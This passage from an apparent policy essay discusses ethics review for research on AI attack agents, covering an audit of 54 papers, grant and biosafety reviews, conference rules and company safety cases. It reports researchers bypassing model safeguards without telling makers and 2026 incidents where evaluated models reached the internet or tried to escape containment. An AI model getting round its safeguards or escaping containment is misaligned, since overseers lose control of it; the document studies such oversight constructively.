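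Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven points, based on the Menlo principles and the 2026 rules of six conferences. They added the point about future models themselves, because none of the conferences' rules cover it. Happe did the main scoring and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers using the same instructions, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

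| Point | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 37% had a separate section, and another 31% discussed ethics elsewhere |
| Who benefits | All named someone, and 56% named at least two groups |
| Benefits and harms | 44% mentioned both, and 7% explicitly weighed them and stated a decision |
| Dual use | 57% recognised it |
| Stronger future models | 17% mentioned their effect, and 4% said they would make misuse worse |
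| Protecting the experiment | 91% described at least one measure, such as an isolated network |
| Ethics review | None of the 9 papers that seemed to need one reported it; one other reported an ethics screening |
| New software flaws | One paper found some, and reported them to the makers |
| Bypassed safeguards | 17% bypassed a model's safeguards, and none reported this to its maker |
| Release | 39% published the code, another 11% printed the instructions for the attack, and 7% restricted access for security reasons |
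| Advice to defenders | 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers, and 24% gave general advice |

Overall, 31 papers (57%) recognised that someone could misuse the agent, but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete step against misuse. The steps that counted were reporting a flaw or a bypassed safeguard to those responsible, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. By contrast, 91% protected the experiment, so researchers in this field evidently know how to take precautions but mostly take them against accidents in their own laboratory.

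The size of the gap depends on what counts as a step. If general advice such as patching counts, the number rises from 8 papers to 17. On Happe and Cito's most generous count, 38 papers took some precaution against misuse and 52 showed some awareness of it. That count implausibly assumes that all researchers who didn't say whether they released their code withheld it for safety. The strict count seems closer to the truth, because people already knew they should patch their computers.

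Researchers who recognise the danger may still do little about it. Of the 31 papers that mentioned dual use, 7 (23%) reported a concrete step, compared with 1 of the other 23 (4%), a difference that could be due to chance. Papers that released their code or attack instructions were more likely to discuss dual use than those that released neither (70% against 44%), perhaps because researchers who publish an attack agent feel obliged to address the risk.

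In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards and did not report telling its maker. In three others, they chose a model with weaker safeguards. A company can often close a gap it knows about, and reporting one takes little more than an email. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to regard bypassing safeguards as a routine part of the method, since both early studies did it. In three papers, researchers did tell a model's maker about dangerous abilities they had seen, so contacting the company was a known option.

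The audit measures only what the papers report. A team may have consulted its ethics board or written to OpenAI and left this out to save space. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so it would be unfair to say they broke those rules. The auditors or their collaborators wrote five of the 54 papers, which gives the auditors some inside knowledge but also a stake in the scoring. The audit also excludes capability evaluations, the kind of work that got out of control in 2026.

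It also gives little reason to think that ordinary peer review used to help. The preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the peer-reviewed papers from the database search. With so few papers, the difference may be due to chance, but if peer review had made discussion of ethics much more common, that would probably have shown up.

### Reviews that act earlier

Stanford University releases certain research grants only after the project has completed its Ethics and Society Review. Applicants describe the risks their project could pose to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The review's founders designed it to cover harms that federal rules exclude from ethics boards' reviews, such as later misuse.

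Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 on the panel's first year, in which it reviewed 41 proposals for AI research. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging, but they reflect only applicants' opinions, and people who depend on a funder have a reason to praise its procedures. This kind of review would have suited the hospital team well, because the panel could have asked whether the team planned to release the agent before they built it. But it doesn't cover researchers who need no grant, and a proposal written in January may describe a much weaker agent than the one the team is running in October.

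American biologists have worked under a similar system for longer. A federal policy from 2014 covered 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making a disease resistant to vaccines. If a project matched both lists, a committee at the researcher's institution assessed it, and the funding agency had to approve a plan for reducing the risk. The government published a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days and, in the meantime, to suspend federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Anyone copying the American rules should therefore check which version is in force.

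The short list of experiments that trigger a review is the most useful part to copy, because researchers can quickly tell whether a project is on it. For attack agents, the list might include software that copies itself, hides from defenders, or can reach systems outside the laboratory. Happe and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which boards with a specific mandate would judge how far a new capability could spread before it is published. For example, an AI model able to sabotage critical infrastructure by itself should stay unpublished, and its makers should test it only in isolation.

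A biological laboratory is expensive to set up, but a language model is cheap to use and an agent costs almost nothing to copy. The American biology rules applied mainly to federally funded work, and a similar rule for AI would not cover the companies that run the strongest models.

Those companies have begun to build their own reviews. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a system of safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The most capable models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment. Staff can order a halt, and a central system then stops a job's output within 35 seconds.

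This is the only one of these early reviews that continues while the agent is running, which is when the 2026 accidents happened. A safety case is also better than a form because someone has to argue for the conclusion, and a reviewer can challenge a weak step. Anyone writing one for the July evaluations would have had to explain why the models could not reach the internet, and would probably have discovered that nobody had considered what would happen if they did. But OpenAI writes the argument, reviews it and decides whether it is good enough.

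Conferences could also give advice before the work begins. Three of the junior researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted this, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the time. Two interviewees remembered an earlier advice service that had closed because few people used it. One explanation was that the researchers who most need advice don't realise their work raises an ethical question. That is a good reason to tie the review to something every team needs, such as funding or access to a model, rather than rely on researchers to volunteer.

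### Questions for each decision

The first task in any of these reviews is to work out who could be affected. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) can help with this. It gives worked examples from its authors' laboratory and discusses how the choice of method changes who has a stake. The questions below cover this task and the rest of the review. Most come from rules or recommendations, and a few from what went wrong in experiments.

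| Decision | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | Who could be harmed, including people outside the study? | Menlo Report; *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* |
| | Would a safer method answer the question, even if it is harder to carry out? | USENIX |
| | Does the study involve people, other people's systems or the public internet, and if so, which ethics board has seen it? | Happe and Cito |
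| | Who has authorised the test, and for which machines? | Lin and colleagues |
| | How would a stronger model change these answers? | Happe and Cito |
| While the work runs | Who has tested the isolation, and did they let the model try to escape? | Anthropic |
| | Does the agent need internet access, and can it finish the task by permitted means? | AI Security Institute |
| | Who is watching, and who can stop the agent without asking anyone? | Lin and colleagues; OpenAI |
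| | Has the model changed since someone last assessed the risk? | AI Security Institute |
| When a finding must be reported | Who can fix the problem, and when did the team tell them? | USENIX |
| | If the team bypassed a model's safeguards, has it told the maker? | Happe and Cito |
| | If something went wrong, what has the team done to put it right? | USENIX |
| When the work is published | Why is it right to publish this, as well as to have done it? | USENIX |
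| | How could someone use the tool for harm? | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy |
| | Which actions does the agent refuse, and what could someone do by modifying it? | Happe and colleagues |
| | What can defenders do against this particular agent? | Happe and Cito |
| | Could a redacted version let reviewers check the result? | ACM CCS |

No single reviewer can ask all of these questions. A university or funder can ask the first group if it has a technical adviser. Whoever operates an experiment should ask the questions about it while it is running, but someone else should check the isolation beforehand. The Toronto team has itself called for a separate review of containment. A conference can ask about reporting and publication, and for proof of an earlier review.

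The hospital team could answer most of the first group of questions well, since it has the hospital's permission, invented records and a copy of the system with no outside connection. It would find the questions about publication harder, because it would need to say what a stranger could do with the agent. If a stranger could do quite a lot, the team should plan for vetted access before it writes any code, because it will be under pressure to release everything once a conference asks for the code.

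### Paperwork without protection

Happe and Cito are sceptical of the new conference rules because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms, which the field already does fairly well. A team that tests known attacks in an isolated laboratory has no new flaw to report and no human subjects, so it could write a careful page about criminal misuse, publish its agent the same day, and meet nearly every requirement. USENIX does ask for mitigations, but it also lets authors list harms they have not mitigated.

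When USENIX made the ethics section compulsory in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of first-round submissions, mainly because the section was missing, according to Hantke and colleagues. The chairs clearly enforced the rule, but a missing section is little evidence that the research was harmful. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. One senior researcher compared overly strict rules to complicated password policies, which lead people to reuse weak passwords.

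On the other hand, more than half of the interviewees said that writing the section helped them think about their research. One had thought about ethics more than for any other conference and now starts from those notes. This is weak evidence, because people who agree to an interview about ethics are probably more interested in it than most, but it shows that the exercise is sometimes useful.

The objection holds for forms that ask only for statements, since Anthropic could sincerely have stated before its 2026 evaluations that its models had no internet access. Reviewers should instead ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as the record of a failed attempt to escape, the date of the message to the software's maker, and the phone number of the person who can stop the run. Conferences could require the same kind of evidence for at least one concrete step against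 misuse. Under the audit's strict definition, 46 of the 54 papers would have had to add such a step.

### Delay

A badly written rule can harm security research. In 2013, countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, added "intrusion software" to their list of controlled goods. Happe and colleagues describe how this interfered with routine work, such as sharing details of a flaw with someone in another country or paying a foreign researcher for finding one. After protests from researchers and large software companies, the United States declined to adopt the rule as written, and the countries narrowed it. The original rule would have hindered many people who were fixing flaws, while criminals would have ignored the licence requirement.

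That experience is a strong argument for reviewing a narrow class of projects. In the audit, only 9 of the 54 studies (17%) seemed to need an ethics review because they involved people, other people's systems or the public internet. As a rough estimate, a board that reviewed such projects and quickly cleared the rest would delay about one project in six.

Also reviewing every project that plans to release its agent would raise the share reviewed considerably, because half of the papers published either their code or their attack instructions. But a review of the release doesn't have to delay the experiment, because it can take place while the agent is running or the team is writing the paper. A few weeks of review is also short compared with the 98 days USENIX takes to reach a decision. If defenders urgently need a warning, the team can warn them privately during the review.

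Review will still cause some delays, and some of them will be harmful. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and if a model would have helped defenders, they go without that help until the review ends. The delay seems justified for a test that could reach strangers' computers, but usually not for an isolated study with nothing to release. If reviewers treat both alike, researchers will soon start avoiding review.

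### Companies judging themselves

Company committees have the best information but the worst conflict of interest. Only OpenAI's own staff, who had seen warning signs, could have stopped the July evaluations in time. Outsiders would not have known that a halt was necessary and could not have ordered one within 35 seconds. Any workable system will therefore leave the decision to stop with the company.

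There is some evidence that companies use that power. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause must have been expensive, but it came two months after a public scandal, when politicians and journalists were paying close attention. It is much less certain that a company would pause as readily for a problem nobody else was likely to discover, and the company's own account can't establish whether it would.

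Before a dangerous test starts, by contrast, there is usually time to ask someone else. An outside evaluator could read the safety case, inspect the isolation and publish any disagreement. Governments could provide this review through institutes that already test models, although the AI Security Institute's accident shows that these institutes need a reviewer too. The evaluator should not depend on the company for future work, because that would give it a reason to agree with the company.

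The Reddit experiment in Zurich suggests that advice alone would probably be too weak. Tests in which a very capable model attacks with its safeguards off should start only with the outside reviewer's approval. Any company employee who sees the agent leave its boundary should be able to stop the test without anyone's approval.
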